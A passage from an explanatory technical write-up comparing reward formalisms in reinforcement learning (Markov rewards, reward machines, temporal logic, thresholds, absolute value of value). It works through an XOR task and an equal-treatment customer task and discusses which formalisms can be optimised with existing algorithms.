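- Linear temporal logic states conditions on a whole run with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, which here requires $a_2$ to follow $a_1$ and $a_1$ to follow $a_2$.
- A nonlinear function can turn an ordinary value into a score. Let the reward be $-1$ for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and 1 for the other two pairs. The acceptable policies have values of $-10$ and 10, the others have $-0.526$ and 0.526, and taking the absolute value gives the desired ordering.

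The printed logical formula lacks the operator "always", so it constrains only the first two actions. That is enough to separate the four deterministic policies, but the explanation beside it describes a rule for every step. With "always" added, the methods differ sharply in how they treat the policy that flips a fair coin at every step:

| Method | Acceptable policies | Unacceptable policies | Fair coin |
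|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in $s_1$ | 4.737 | 0 | 2.368 |
| Two thresholds | feasible | not feasible | feasible |
| Reward machine | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Temporal logic with "always" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 10 | 0.526 | 0 |

None of these formalisms simply replaces Markov rewards. A logical formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can give deterministic policies only two different scores. That is too few to rank three policies strictly, as Alice did when she considered some mistakes worse than others. A reward machine can express every ordering that a Markov reward can, because a reward machine with one internal state is a Markov reward. But a small change in a policy's probabilities changes its reward-machine score only slightly, whereas it can make a temporal-logic score jump. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, temporal logic,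 regularised learning, nonlinear functions of value and long-run average reward can each express an ordering that the other four can't.

Reward machines and temporal logic both score single runs and average the scores, so neither can express the customer task. A designer can express it by taking the absolute value of the average. With a reward of 1 for offering a discount and $-1$ for not offering one, the policies that treat customers alike then score 1 and the others score 0.

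Subramani and colleagues doubt that going beyond averages over runs would gain much. When only finitely many runs are possible, any ordering of lotteries over runs that such averages can't express violates the independence or continuity axiom of expected utility theory. This objection is persuasive if Alice cares only about what happens in each run, but she has an ordinary reason to care about equal treatment, which is a property of the policy.

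Their comparison covers only policies whose action probabilities depend on the current state. They note that some results change for agents with memory. For example, suppose two agents each choose an action in $s_0$ by flipping a coin, then one switches actions in $s_1$ and the other repeats its first action. Both have the same discounted visits, so no thresholds on Markov rewards can separate them, but the reward on the enlarged state gives them 4.737 and 0, respectively.

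### What Bob can optimise

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They did not study how hard the formalisms are to optimise, and only suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. One of these can apply any function to the values of several rewards, but needs up to $|S|^2|A|$ rewards to reach its full expressiveness, which is 400 for ten states and four actions.

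Enlarged states and reward machines fit existing algorithms best, because Bob still maximises a discounted sum of rewards. The absolute value in the XOR example is also easy to maximise, because Bob can solve two ordinary problems, one that maximises the value and one that minimises it, and keep the policy whose value is further from zero.

With thresholds, the difficulty of finding an acceptable policy depends on whether Bob may randomise. If he may, and he knows the environment, he can use a linear program to find a visitation vector that satisfies the flow equations and the thresholds. The policy he recovers from it may be randomised. Finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, because the subset-sum problem can be reduced to it. In the reduction, an agent passes through a row of states and can collect or skip a given amount in each, and two opposite thresholds require the collected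 amounts to add up to an exact total.

Planners can also handle temporal logic in known environments. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024) includes a linear program for average reward whose unknowns are again the frequencies of state-action pairs, now measured over the long run. Learning by trial and error is harder when a formula contains "always". In the XOR task, if Bob chooses the wrong action 1% of the time, he will almost surely repeat an action eventually, so he scores 0, the same as $\pi_{11}$. The reward machine would give him nearly the maximum reward, so he could tell that he was close.
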